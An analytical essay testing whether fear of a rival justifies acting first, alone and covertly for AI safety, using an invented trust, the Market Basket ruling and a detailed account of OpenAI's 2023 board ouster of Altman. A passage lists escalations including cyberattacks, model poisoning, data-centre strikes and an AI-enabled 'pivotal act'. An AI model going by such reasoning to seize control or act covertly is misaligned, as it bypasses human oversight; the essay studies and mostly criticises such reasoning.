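# Acting first for the sake of AI safety: whether fear of losing control to a manipulative rival can justify unilateral, uncooperative action

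## The question and the argument in six premises

Some people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe worry mainly about who will control the technology. They expect a particular rival, perhaps a colleague, a competing company or a foreign government, to outmanoeuvre them, take control and use it recklessly. If they are right, they may lose their chance to act by waiting until everyone agrees. So they consider acting early, alone and without warning. Generals and company directors have long reasoned this way. Whether the reasoning is sound depends on several separate claims, which are easy to accept together without checking each one.

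In an invented case, a charitable trust with five trustees controls an AI company. Three of them think the chair, who is also a trustee, will release a system that nobody has tested properly. The remaining trustee always votes with her. Today the three can remove her by three votes to two. But she is very persuasive, and next month she will spend a week abroad with one of the three, who admits to finding her hard to resist. All three expect her to have the majority by the end of that trip. A regular meeting falls on Tuesday, and the trust's rules let a majority dismiss the chair there without notice. Should they dismiss her then, without telling her beforehand?

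### Definitions

The three trustees are the safety-minded actor in this story, meaning a person, board, company or state whose main stated reason for acting is to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI. The word "stated" matters because someone who simply wants power can give the same reason. The chair is the rival, the party the actor expects to gain control. A rival can also be a company, a state or an AI system.

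An action is unilateral when the actor takes it without the agreement of others who have a stake in it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies such situations, in which each of several agents can start something that significantly affects the others. An action is uncooperative when it breaks an agreement or violates an expectation of fair dealing that others rely on, for example through secrecy or surprise.

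An act can have one of these two properties without the other. A trustee who announces in January that she will resign in March, and gives her reasons, acts unilaterally because she asks nobody's permission. The others may be worse off without her, but she is still cooperating, because she breaks no promise and leaves them time to adjust. Tuesday's vote would be lawful, since the three would stay within their powers, but it would be uncooperative. If the trustees have always taken complaints directly to the chair, she would have good reason to feel ambushed.

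A Delaware judge recently ruled on a real dispute that closely resembles the invented one, except that it did not involve AI. Laster (2026), in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, found for three directors of Market Basket, a New England grocery chain, who had suspended their chief executive without warning and later dismissed him. When an earlier board fired him in 2014, a walkout by employees and a boycott by customers nearly bankrupted the company. In spring 2025 the three directors, a majority on a board of five, heard rumours that his lieutenants were preparing another walkout. They formed a committee of only themselves, so that his one remaining ally on the board would not hear their deliberations, and then suspended him. By the time of the trial nobody disputed that the directors had the legal power to do this, and the parties fought only over whether they had used it fairly.

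On that point, Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* (2026), a law firm's summary of the ruling, explains that under Delaware law a chief executive's ability to fight back does not by itself entitle him to advance warning from the board, but the board must not actively deceive him. A court can find a surprise move valid while judges still disagree about whether colleagues should treat each other that way. Laster, for example, quotes and criticises a 2016 order in which the Delaware Supreme Court was reluctant to encourage board factions to make "Pearl Harbor-like plans". How uncooperative the Market Basket directors were depends on what the chief executive had a right to expect, and they had at least given him a written list of complaints the previous August.

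Action is preemptive if it is taken against an attack or seizure of control that is about to happen. It is preventive if it is taken against a threat that the actor expects later, while the actor still has the advantage. The Market Basket directors had evidence from two independent sources that preparations for a walkout were already under way, so their case is close to preemptive. The trustees would be acting preventively, because they have only a prediction about a trip and the chair has not yet spoken to their colleague.

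### The argument for acting first

The case for Tuesday's vote, and for much more drastic acts, rests on six premises.

1. The actor can stop the rival now and probably cannot later.
2. If the actor waits, the rival will probably gain control and use it much worse.
3. No warning, bargain or outside check would hold.
4. Waiting or talking would let the rival corrupt the actor's judgement, information or votes.
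5. Acting first would still succeed after others react.
6. The harm to the rival's claims, to legitimacy and to trust is smaller than the harm averted.

Therefore the actor should act now, alone and without warning. (Legitimacy here means the acceptance by those affected that an actor has the right to decide. It can be missing where legal power is present.)

The conclusion depends on every one of these premises. If premise 1 is false and the trustees will still have their majority in six months, they can watch what the chair does and vote on evidence instead of a forecast. If premise 2 is false, they are about to lose an argument, which is common for trustees and not a catastrophe. Showing that the chair would make mistakes is not enough to establish premise 2, because the comparison is with how things would go if she did not gain control.

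Premise 3 often rests on a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be able to gain by breaking its promise. Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, report an example from the early years of OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, testified that Elon Musk, a cofounder, had wanted total control of any for-profit OpenAI entity and had promised to reduce that control over time. Altman did not believe the promise because, in his experience, the leaders of successful start-ups rarely give up power. Musk was suing him at the time, so his account is not neutral. Even if it is accurate, Altman's distrust gave him a reason to refuse the deal, which he could do openly. He would have needed the other premises as well to justify secrecy or surprise.

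A bargain can also be useful without being fully reliable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not trample them if powerful AI gave it a decisive advantage. The paper concedes that a credible promise looks hard to make if adversaries are very confident that they would be trampled. If they are uncertain, which the paper considers more realistic, partial assurances might keep their fear below the level at which they would start a preventive conflict. This is a problem for premise 3 as people usually hold it, because it is easy to assume that a promise must be fully reliable to help at all.

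Options are also easy to leave out. The LessWrong essay *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* presented OpenAI's directors in November 2023 as choosing between firing Altman and watching him finish taking control. A commenter replied that he did not see how these were the only choices. The trustees could require four votes for any release of a new system, ask a court or regulator to look at the company, or send someone else on the trip.

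Premise 4 makes even a conversation with the chair look dangerous. Without it, the three could tell her on Monday what they plan for Tuesday, hear her reply, and vote anyway. The worry is manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or corrupts a person's judgement, as opposed to giving reasons or using force. If the chair spends the week abroad showing their colleague sound test results, and he changes his mind, she has given him reasons rather than manipulated him, and the other two should probably want to see the results too. So to establish premise 4, the trustees must predict not only that the chair will change their colleague's vote, but that she will do it by manipulating him.

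The act must also withstand the backlash. A dismissed chair can sue, the staff can threaten to leave, and donors can take her side. OpenAI's board removed Altman, but he was back within the same month, according to CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*. A move that fails like this can leave the rival stronger than before and the actor without credibility.

### How sure the actor has to be

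The argument needs all six premises to be true, so it can be doubtful even if each one is likely. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates the probability of a related argument, that the threat of sabotage by China would stop the United States from building superintelligence alone. That argument requires that China would expect to be disempowered, that it would then attack American AI projects, and that the United States would back down. Delaney gives these claims probabilities of about 70%, 60% and 60%, each conditional on the ones before, which multiply to roughly 25%. By the same method, an actor who was 80% sure of each of the six premises, given the ones before, would be only about 26% sure of them all.

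That calculation is a useful warning, but it isn't quite the right test. First, the premises are not independent. If the chair is a practised liar, she is more likely to misuse control, break a bargain and corrupt a colleague, so confidence in one claim should raise confidence in the others. It also means that a single misjudgement of her character would undermine them all. Second, an act can be worth doing even if there is only a 26% chance that all six premises are true, provided enough is at stake.

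A rough expected-value comparison handles the stakes better. Let $H$ be the harm the rival would do with control, and $p$ the probability that this harm comes about if nobody tries to stop it. Let $s$ be the chance that acting first would prevent it, and $a$ the chance that the best patient alternative would, whether that is a warning, a bargain, an outside check or a later vote. Let $C$ be the extra cost of acting first: the wrong done to the rival and the damage to legitimacy and trust. Then acting first does better than waiting only if

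$$p\,(s - a)\,H > C.$$

Premise 2 is that $p$ and $H$ are large. Premises 1, 3 and 4 are reasons to think $a$ is small, premise 5 is that $s$ is large, and premise 6 is roughly the inequality itself. Suppose the trustees put $p$ at 50%, $s$ at 60% and $a$ at 40%. The left side is then a tenth of $H$, so $H$ must be more than ten times $C$ to justify the ambush. An AI catastrophe may seem easily large enough, but this example assumes that the surprise vote is more likely to work than the patient alternative. If they are equally likely to work, the left side is zero, and no catastrophe is large enough to justify the vote. If the alternative is more likely to work, higher stakes count against acting first. The size of the feared disaster therefore cannot settle the question without some estimate of what the alternatives would achieve. The actor also incurs $C$ in every case, even if the rival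 would have done nothing wrong.

Experience may not correct these estimates much. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, which draws lessons from American military history, points out that heading off a threat may destroy the evidence that it existed. At Market Basket, some evidence did turn up afterwards. Goodwin reports that suspended lieutenants visited company locations to rally employees, and that the investigation found the chief executive had probably supported plans for a walkout. The rallying fits what the directors feared, but their decision to suspend him may have provoked it.

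### Prudent, permitted or required

Even if all six premises hold in some case, the meaning of "should" in the conclusion is still not obvious. It might mean that the act is prudent, a good bet for reaching the actor's own goals. It might also mean that the act is morally permitted, so the actor does no wrong by it, or that it is morally required, so holding back would be wrong.

An act can be prudent without being morally permitted. Forging a resignation letter from the chair's ally might be a very prudent move for the trustees, but few people would defend it. Premise 6 is meant to get the argument from prudence to permission, and how far it succeeds depends on one's moral views. Someone who judges acts purely by their results will think premise 6 is enough to make the act permitted, and also required if nothing else would do better. Someone who thinks people have a claim not to be deceived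 or pushed out, even when overriding that claim would do more good than harm, will want something more, perhaps that the rival has already done something to forfeit it. A forecast of what the chair will do next month is weak evidence that she has already forfeited hers. It is harder still to show that the trustees are required to act if they would be risking their livelihoods, since most people think morality leaves at least some sacrifices optional.

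Predicting what states will do is separate from judging what they should do. Delaney distinguishes the claim that states will deter each other by threatening sabotage from the claim that this is the safest path, and a person can accept the first claim and reject the second. A victory in court also does not show that an act was right. In the Market Basket case, Laster asked whether the directors had acted in good faith and on a rational view of the company's interests, with the burden of proof on the chief executive. He did not have to decide whether suspending the chief executive was their best option.

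### The acts at issue

At the mild end, a board dismisses its chief executive by surprise, or a majority rewrites the voting rules before a hostile bloc can form. Employees might hide results from a manager they distrust, leak documents, or leave together to found a competing laboratory, and a supplier might cut off a rival's chips. States have harsher means. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder of escalation that includes cyberattacks, the poisoning of models and, in extreme cases, the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. A state could act because it fears a rival's strategic advantage, or because it fears the rival will build a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Delaney's list of possible attacks extends to assassinating researchers, missile strikes and nuclear detonations. Some writers have also imagined a single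 "pivotal act", usually done with powerful AI, that ends the danger from all other AI projects. Harsher acts make $C$ larger and have to survive a fiercer reaction, so reasons that justify a surprise vote may fall far short of justifying a cyberattack.

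## The removal of Sam Altman by OpenAI's board in November 2023

A surprise board vote is among the mildest forms of unilateral, uncooperative action, and the best evidence about one comes from OpenAI. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of its six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without warning him. Most of the staff then threatened to leave. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors had agreed to leave the board.

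Early accounts relied heavily on unnamed sources. Sworn testimony came later, when Elon Musk's lawyers questioned the people involved for his 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI over its shift towards profit. Ilya Sutskever, who in 2023 was OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors, gave a deposition on 1 October 2025. He and Altman testified before a jury in Oakland, California, in May 2026, and the jurors heard from several others by video.

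Most of these witnesses had something to gain or lose. Sutskever's stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion when he testified at the trial, Reuters reports, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. He also runs a competing company, so he had interests both for and against OpenAI. He was describing events nearly two years old and often said he did not remember.

### What the board could do and what it knew

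OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2023 the nonprofit's board also controlled a for-profit subsidiary, which sold products such as ChatGPT and depended on Microsoft for money and computing power. The directors did not answer to shareholders. They could hire and dismiss the chief executive and choose the board's members, so a majority could in principle remake the whole board at a single meeting.

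Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, thought at first that this structure could resist pressure from investors. But it worked only if managers told the directors what was going on. She testified at the trial that the board had "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior managers (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, told the jury that a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission.

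Some of the directors' complaints came from their own experience. Helen Toner, another director, testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from social media, according to the Daily Journal. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports similar testimony from Shivon Zilis, then a director, that the board "voiced extreme concern" that nobody had told it about the release. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her testimony would be weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with Toner's.

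That lapse may have been innocent, since OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to become a sensation and its managers may have thought the launch too minor to report. Even so, the directors were supposed to make sure the company developed AI for everyone's benefit. If they heard about products only after the public did, they could not judge how carefully Altman was running the company.

### A new majority and a quarrel over a paper

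The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Zilis, the investor Reid Hoffman and the former congressman Will Hurd had all left by July, for different reasons, leaving six. Altman could count on Greg Brockman, the company's president. Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, were independent directors, meaning they did not work for OpenAI. Sutskever did work there, and if he joined the independent directors, they would have four votes to two.

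In his deposition, Sutskever said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. He objected to the word "planning" because removal had not been feasible before. He agreed that he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after the board departures. Delay therefore helped him until the summer of 2023, whereas an actor who believes premise 1, that the rival can be stopped now and probably not later, would expect it to hurt.

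That may have changed in October, when Toner and two co-authors published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how governments and AI companies can show that they mean what they say. The paper compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI employees. The New York Times reported at the time that Altman had reprimanded Toner. In an email to colleagues, he called the paper dangerous to OpenAI, especially while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Senior leaders, including Sutskever, then discussed whether Toner should leave the board.

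Sutskever's testimony supports part of this account and complicates the rest. He thought it strange for a director to publish such an article and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He discussed Toner's possible departure with Altman and admitted that he had supported removing her or asking her to go. Yet a few weeks later he voted with her to dismiss Altman, so the two sides on the board were much less fixed than a count of four against two suggests.

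### The secret memo

Toner said the effort to remove Altman began with a conversation in which Sutskever confided his worries about him. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports her testimony that the directors had no single reason for dismissing Altman but saw a pattern of behavior related to his honesty and his resistance to oversight.

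Sutskever then discussed the matter with all three independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He put together a 52-page memo. Its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever thought Altman should be dismissed. He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

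He kept it from Altman because he believed that Altman, if he learned of the discussions, "would just find a way to make them disappear". Whether or not this fear was reasonable, it is almost exactly premise 4. The secrecy also meant that nobody who disagreed with the memo had a chance to correct it before the directors acted on it, which was a problem however persuasive Altman was.

The memo needed checking because most or all of its screenshots came from one person, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. It also contained a claim about why Altman had left an earlier job, which Murati had heard from another executive and passed on to Sutskever. Sutskever did not check the claim with that executive. He did not speak to several other people who appeared in the memo either, and when a lawyer asked why, he said it had not occurred to him. The memo suggested that the directors talk to certain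 colleagues, but he did not know whether they did.

One accusation in the memo related to the safety of an actual product, a model called GPT-4 Turbo. According to the memo, Altman had lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer, had said about the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed new models. At the trial, Musk's lawyer went further, contending that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer testified that if this was true, no board could accept it, even if the model turned out to be safe. But Sutskever had never asked Kwon about it and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He said that in 2023 he had thought he knew Altman's position on this, but that he knew it only secondhand.

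Sutskever, who wrote the memo that was the directors' main document, now thinks secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". That is a serious admission, though it doesn't mean the memo was wrong. When asked, he said he had not since learned any facts that changed his view on the GPT-4 Turbo question. Murati confirmed much of the general charge against Altman, testifying under oath that he told different people opposite things, sowed distrust among the executives and was at times deceptive with her.

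But Murati also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the board to justify his removal more fully. Reuters reports that Sutskever, by contrast, told the jury that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Both accounts can be true, since a person can discuss a dismissal for months and still oppose it when it comes. But if Murati's account is right, the main source for the memo did not accept its conclusion, and the directors could have learned this by asking her.

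Several witnesses called Altman dishonest, but their accounts overlap. The directors' view rested partly on Sutskever's memo, which rested mostly on information from Murati. Toner's and McCauley's own experience of being kept uninformed is separate evidence. The Market Basket directors had independent reports that a walkout was being prepared, whereas OpenAI's directors had to infer from reports of Altman's past behaviour what he would do with more power.

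### Five days in November

On 17 November the directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They removed him and Brockman from the board, and Brockman resigned from the company the same day. The directors named Murati interim chief executive and then said almost nothing more.

That silence hurt the directors badly, although they may have had reasons for it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, suggested that week that the board had many small pieces of evidence but no decisive one. People often judge a case built on many examples by the weakest. The directors may also have feared lawsuits. But their silence left staff to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation without details. Even Emmett Shear, whom the board soon appointed to replace Murati, could not get a full explanation and threatened to leave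 unless the board gave him one.

Altman and his allies were much quicker to contact the staff. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, testified that he offered to create an AI project for Altman, Brockman and any employees who left with them. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*, describes that offer as an attempt to prevent OpenAI's collapse and protect Microsoft's investment. The offer also made the staff's threat to quit far more believable, because they would have somewhere to go. Sutskever testified that he avoided the internet for most of that weekend and did not at first know about Microsoft's plan.

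On Saturday the directors considered a merger with Anthropic, a competitor. Sutskever recalled a proposal for Anthropic to take over the leadership, though he did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders, joined a call with the board. Sutskever was very unhappy with the idea, but he remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended very quickly, he said, after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. His testimony suggests that the directors had not settled who would run OpenAI without Altman, but not that they dismissed him in order to merge with Anthropic. The idea of a merger is unlikely to have reassured an employee who already suspected a coup.

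The directors also disagreed about whether to accept the loss of the company. At a meeting after the dismissal, executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. Her answer shocked many people, but OpenAI's mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits everyone. If Altman in full control would harm that goal, losing the company could be better than returning it to him. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with Toner, but at that point his answer was "definitely" no.

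On Monday employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman and the only one who worked at OpenAI, also signed. He testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. The three independent directors still had the votes to hold out, because Altman and Brockman were no longer on the board, but doing so risked losing nearly all the staff.

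Employees may have signed the letter without believing that Altman was honest. They owned equity whose value depended on the company's survival, and many probably signed because their colleagues had. Murati feared the company "completely blowing up" even though she had complained about Altman herself. The employees' reasons made little practical difference to the directors, since OpenAI could not operate without its staff. Sutskever said he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way.

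Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley would leave the board, while D'Angelo would stay and be joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-head of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman later testified that the old board's departure had been a key condition. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that he wanted a board that was "stable" and that "would work with me". But neither he nor Brockman regained a board seat as part of the deal, and D'Angelo, who kept his, had voted to dismiss him.

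### Altman's answer and the outside review

Altman told the jury that he had not been trying to deceive the board. He attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, and said it had felt like "an incredible betrayal". When Musk's lawyer listed the former colleagues who had said under oath that he was deceptive, Altman said he disagreed with them. The most detailed accusations concern private conversations, so on many points a reader has to judge whether to believe those witnesses or Altman.

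Altman has been franker about how little power the board turned out to have. In a 2024 podcast that the lawyer played in court, he said the directors had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure of its own. His admission supports the directors' worry about a chief executive whom nobody could check. It also means that their main power, the ability to fire him, was too weak for what they tried to do with it.

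The November 2023 agreement also led to an outside review. Taylor and Summers formed a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It found that the dismissal followed from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The directors had not expected to destabilise the company. They had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond to their concerns.

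The review deserves some caution because OpenAI published only a summary, and the committee consisted of two directors who had joined under the deal that restored Altman. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence but was too removed from the process to judge the investigation. His sworn testimony does match the review's finding that the board's process was rushed, which he attributed to the directors' inexperience in board matters.

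WilmerHale's finding about safety means that no particular worry about a dangerous product triggered the vote, but safety could still have mattered to the directors. McCauley testified that doubts were growing about whether the board was really overseeing the for-profit business, at a time when "the stakes" for AI safety were "going to get a lot higher". Someone can lose trust in a chief executive over ordinary dishonesty and conclude that he should not be in charge of something much more dangerous later. This preventive reason for acting requires a longer chain of inference than a reason based on a planned unsafe release.

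### What the 2026 verdict decided

The trial that produced most of this testimony did not settle whether the directors were right. Musk claimed that OpenAI and its leaders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury unanimously found that he had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the verdict was only advisory, but that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day.

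The jurors therefore never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that they also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped in a breach. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates for different claims as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, all more than a year before the dismissal. Lawyers raised the events of November 2023 mainly as evidence of Altman's character and of how OpenAI governed itself, and the verdict did not settle whether he had lied to the board.

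Later rulings have not changed this. On 19 May, Musk asked for a separate final judgment, which would let him appeal while other parts of the case continued. The judge adopted the verdict in a written order the next day. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language legal article covering events up to August, the judge had not granted Musk's request and Musk had not yet filed a notice of appeal. The remaining claims are mostly about competition law, and the judge has ordered mediation on the whole dispute. An appeal by Musk's company xAI that made news over the summer is part of a separate trade secrets case.

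### Cornered directors or patient ones

Within days of the dismissal, Mowshowitz published the best-known version of the directors' side of the story. He believed Altman had long been trying to gain full control of OpenAI and saw an opening in the quarrel over Toner's paper. If Altman removed Toner, he would then reshape the rest of the board, so in Mowshowitz's view the directors had to act while they had the votes. Mowshowitz admitted that no outsider knew the directors' actual motives.

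If he was right, they faced something close to an imminent threat. Altman did criticise Toner, and Sutskever's testimony confirms that the two men discussed her removal. The vote count also gives the theory some support. If Toner had left, the three remaining sceptics would still have outvoted Altman and Brockman three to two, but only if all three voted together. One new director friendly to Altman would then have produced a tie.

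By the same arithmetic, much still had to happen before Altman was safe. On a simple count of all six votes, he and Brockman needed two more to remove Toner, so Sutskever's support alone was not enough. Unless Toner resigned under pressure, Altman also had to win over McCauley or D'Angelo, and then get a friendly replacement appointed. Sutskever could have made this harder by refusing to help, without dismissing anyone.

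Sutskever's deposition suggests instead that the board removed Altman because Sutskever, who had wanted him gone for at least a year, finally had the votes. The majority he had been waiting for had existed for about four months by then. Toner's account fits this explanation better than Mowshowitz's, since she traced the decision to Sutskever approaching other directors and to a long pattern of behaviour by Altman. When a lawyer asked Sutskever why the process had been rushed, he answered that the board was inexperienced, and did not say that Altman was about to remove Toner. His answers were brief and nobody asked him directly about the timing, so this is suggestive rather than decisive.

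Sutskever's motives may have differed from those of the other three directors. He had waited for a majority, while they may have begun to think seriously about dismissing Altman only when he came to them. Toner in particular had reason to believe that her own seat was at risk. A long-standing loss of trust could explain why the directors wanted Altman out, and the quarrel over the paper could explain why they acted in November. Sutskever described his long wait under oath, so the evidence for it is much better than the evidence that Altman was about to capture the board. That claim still depends largely on what outsiders inferred he would do next.

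Sutskever's change of sides poses another problem for the theory. He told the court that he disliked Toner's article because a director should not publish such a thing, so he may have agreed with Altman about removing her without being under his influence. His support for her removal would show how easily the majority could have been lost only if Altman had persuaded him.

### Which premises the evidence supports

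The outcome most clearly contradicts the fifth of the six premises, that acting first would still succeed after others react. The dismissal lasted five days, and three of the four directors lost their seats as a result. Afterwards, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, worried that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. Bad luck played some part, but the directors had prepared little for how staff or Microsoft would react, and they had not secured Sutskever's commitment to see the fight through.

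The second half of Premise 1 is better supported here than the first. The directors had reason to think their majority was fragile, since it depended on a director who had recently considered removing one of the others. But they could not stop Altman even while they had that majority, because they had the votes to dismiss him but not the support to make the dismissal last. The advantage they were afraid of losing was therefore smaller than they thought.

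On premise 4, there is good evidence of what Sutskever feared but much less that he was right. He believed Altman would make the discussions disappear, and others testified that Altman had deceived them. But Sutskever said he finally withdrew his support from the other directors because of the prospect of OpenAI's collapse. Keeping the discussions secret from Altman was meant to prevent private manipulation, but it gave no protection against this pressure, which may also have been a fair warning.

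Nobody seriously tested premise 3, that no warning, bargain or outside check would hold. Sutskever's testimony describes no formal warning to Altman and no outside investigation before the vote. After the vote, the two sides struck a bargain that included new directors and a review by an outside law firm. They reached it only under extreme pressure, so it does not show that Altman would have accepted something similar in October, but it is some evidence that bargaining with him was not hopeless.

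Premise 2, about what Altman would do with control, remains open. The testimony gives real grounds for doubting his candour with the board. But concluding that his control would lead to a much worse outcome for the world also requires claims about how he would run the company and what its systems would be able to do, which the witnesses could not establish. Later events cannot settle the matter either, because Altman returned to a company that the dismissal had changed, and nobody can observe how he would have behaved if the directors had left him alone or confronted him openly.

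The last step is premise 6, the comparison of costs. The dismissal failed, so it achieved very little. It damaged the board, frightened the staff and left the chief executive feeling betrayed, and it produced only an outside review and a few new directors. Supporters can fairly reply that the directors should be judged on what they knew at the time, when success may have looked likely. But the directors could easily have improved their estimate by asking Murati, who was the main source for the memo and their choice to replace Altman. She could have told them beforehand that she did not want him to go.

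## Shifting power and promises that cannot be enforced

OpenAI's directors had less power than their votes suggested. But suppose an actor really can stop a rival today and will be weaker next year, as in premise 1. Political scientists have long studied this situation under the name of preventive war. They ask why the two sides don't reach a deal, since war destroys things that both want, so some division of what they are fighting over would leave both better off than fighting.

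In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) gave two main answers that do not require anyone to be irrational. States may hide or exaggerate their strength, so that each misjudges what the other would accept. Or they may understand each other perfectly and still fight because of a commitment problem, as in premise 3. The commitment problem is also much of the reason premise 1 is persuasive, since an actor could safely become weaker if a promise made today would bind the rival next year.

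### Why a weakening side may fight

A state may be likely to win a war against its neighbour now but likely to lose one in ten years. To prevent an attack, the neighbour might offer it a generous, permanent share of the disputed territory. But both sides know that the neighbour could take most of that share back once it is strong. The weakening state may therefore attack while it can, even though both sides would do better under the promise if it could be enforced.

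Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalized this story. Bargaining breaks down when one side's gain in power from one period to the next exceeds what the two sides together save by not fighting. So the shift has to be both large and fast. If power shifts slowly, the rising side can compensate the other along the way. The three trustees in the invented case face about the fastest shift possible, because one changed vote would cost them their majority. A company that expects to lose its technical lead over five years has a weaker case for acting first.

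Sometimes the thing in dispute is itself a source of power, such as the Golan Heights in the war of 1967. In a later model of Fearon's, which Powell analyses, the two sides never fight as long as small concessions shift power only slightly. The weaker side gives way step by step, even though each concession makes the next harder to refuse. Fighting can break out if power jumps at some point, for example when one side gains a mountain pass.

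Voting power on a board also shifts abruptly. A group of three trustees on a board of five controls every decision, but loses that control if it loses one seat. A trustee might therefore sensibly give way on a dozen policies and still refuse to give up a seat. This helps explain why a quarrel over Helen Toner's seat could alarm OpenAI's other directors, although they would have kept their majority if only she had left.

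Powell also compares war with a contract dispute. Two companies will prefer binding arbitration to an expensive lawsuit if their chances of winning are about the same either way, but only if the loser has to comply. Often nobody can force states to comply. Directors and companies usually have courts, and sometimes regulators, to enforce their agreements, so someone inside a company cannot assume that a pessimistic theory about states applies to them.

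### A two-period version

The condition can be worked out in a much simplified model with only two periods. Let control in the present be worth 1 to the actor, and control in the future be worth $W$. If the actor moves now, it wins control of both periods with probability $p_1$ and otherwise gets nothing. If it fights later, it wins with probability $p_2$. Acting now costs $c$. Acting first is therefore worth

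$$p_1(1 + W) - c.$$

The best the rival can offer for the present is all of it, which is worth 1. For the future, the rival will not keep a promise to leave the actor more than it could expect to win by fighting at that point, which is a share $p_2$. (This ignores the cost of the later fight, which would move the split a little.) The best peaceful offer is then worth $1 + p_2W$, and acting first is better only if

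$$W(p_1 - p_2) > (1 - p_1) + c.$$

The left side is what the actor would lose in the future from its decline. The right side is what it risks now by acting, plus the cost of the act. Some invented numbers show how much the comparison depends on $W$.

| Value of the future, $W$ | Chance of winning, now and later | Cost, $c$ | Left side | Right side | Does acting first pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
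| 1 | 0.6, then 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | No |
| 10 | 0.6, then 0.2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 100 | 0.6, then 0.55 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 100 | 0.6, then 0.55 | 10 | 5 | 10.4 | No |

The model treats $p_1$ as known, but an actor can easily overestimate it, as OpenAI's directors did. If the true value of $p_1$ in the second row is 0.3, the left side falls to 1 and the right side rises to 1.2, so the act is no longer worthwhile.

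The model also assumes that the rival's control is worth nothing to the actor. That may be roughly true if the rival would cause human extinction, but most rivals would do some good things with power. Suppose the actor thinks a world under the rival would be nine-tenths as good as one under its own control. Everything in the second row except the cost then shrinks to a tenth of its size, so the left entry becomes 0.4 and the right becomes 0.54. This is why premise 1 can justify little without premise 2, that the rival would use control much worse.

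### When the future is very large

People who worry about an AI catastrophe often think $W$ is enormous, because it includes everyone who might live later. At $W = 100$, even a fall of one percentage point in the chance of winning is enough to justify acting first. Almost any actor can find some reason to think its chances will be a point worse next year, so this argument would justify nearly anyone in acting first.

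President Eisenhower reasoned in a similar way in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely. He feared that this cost would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, the government would have to consider whether its "duty to future generations" required it to start a war at the best moment it could choose. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann had considered similar action in the years before. The United States never started such a war, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

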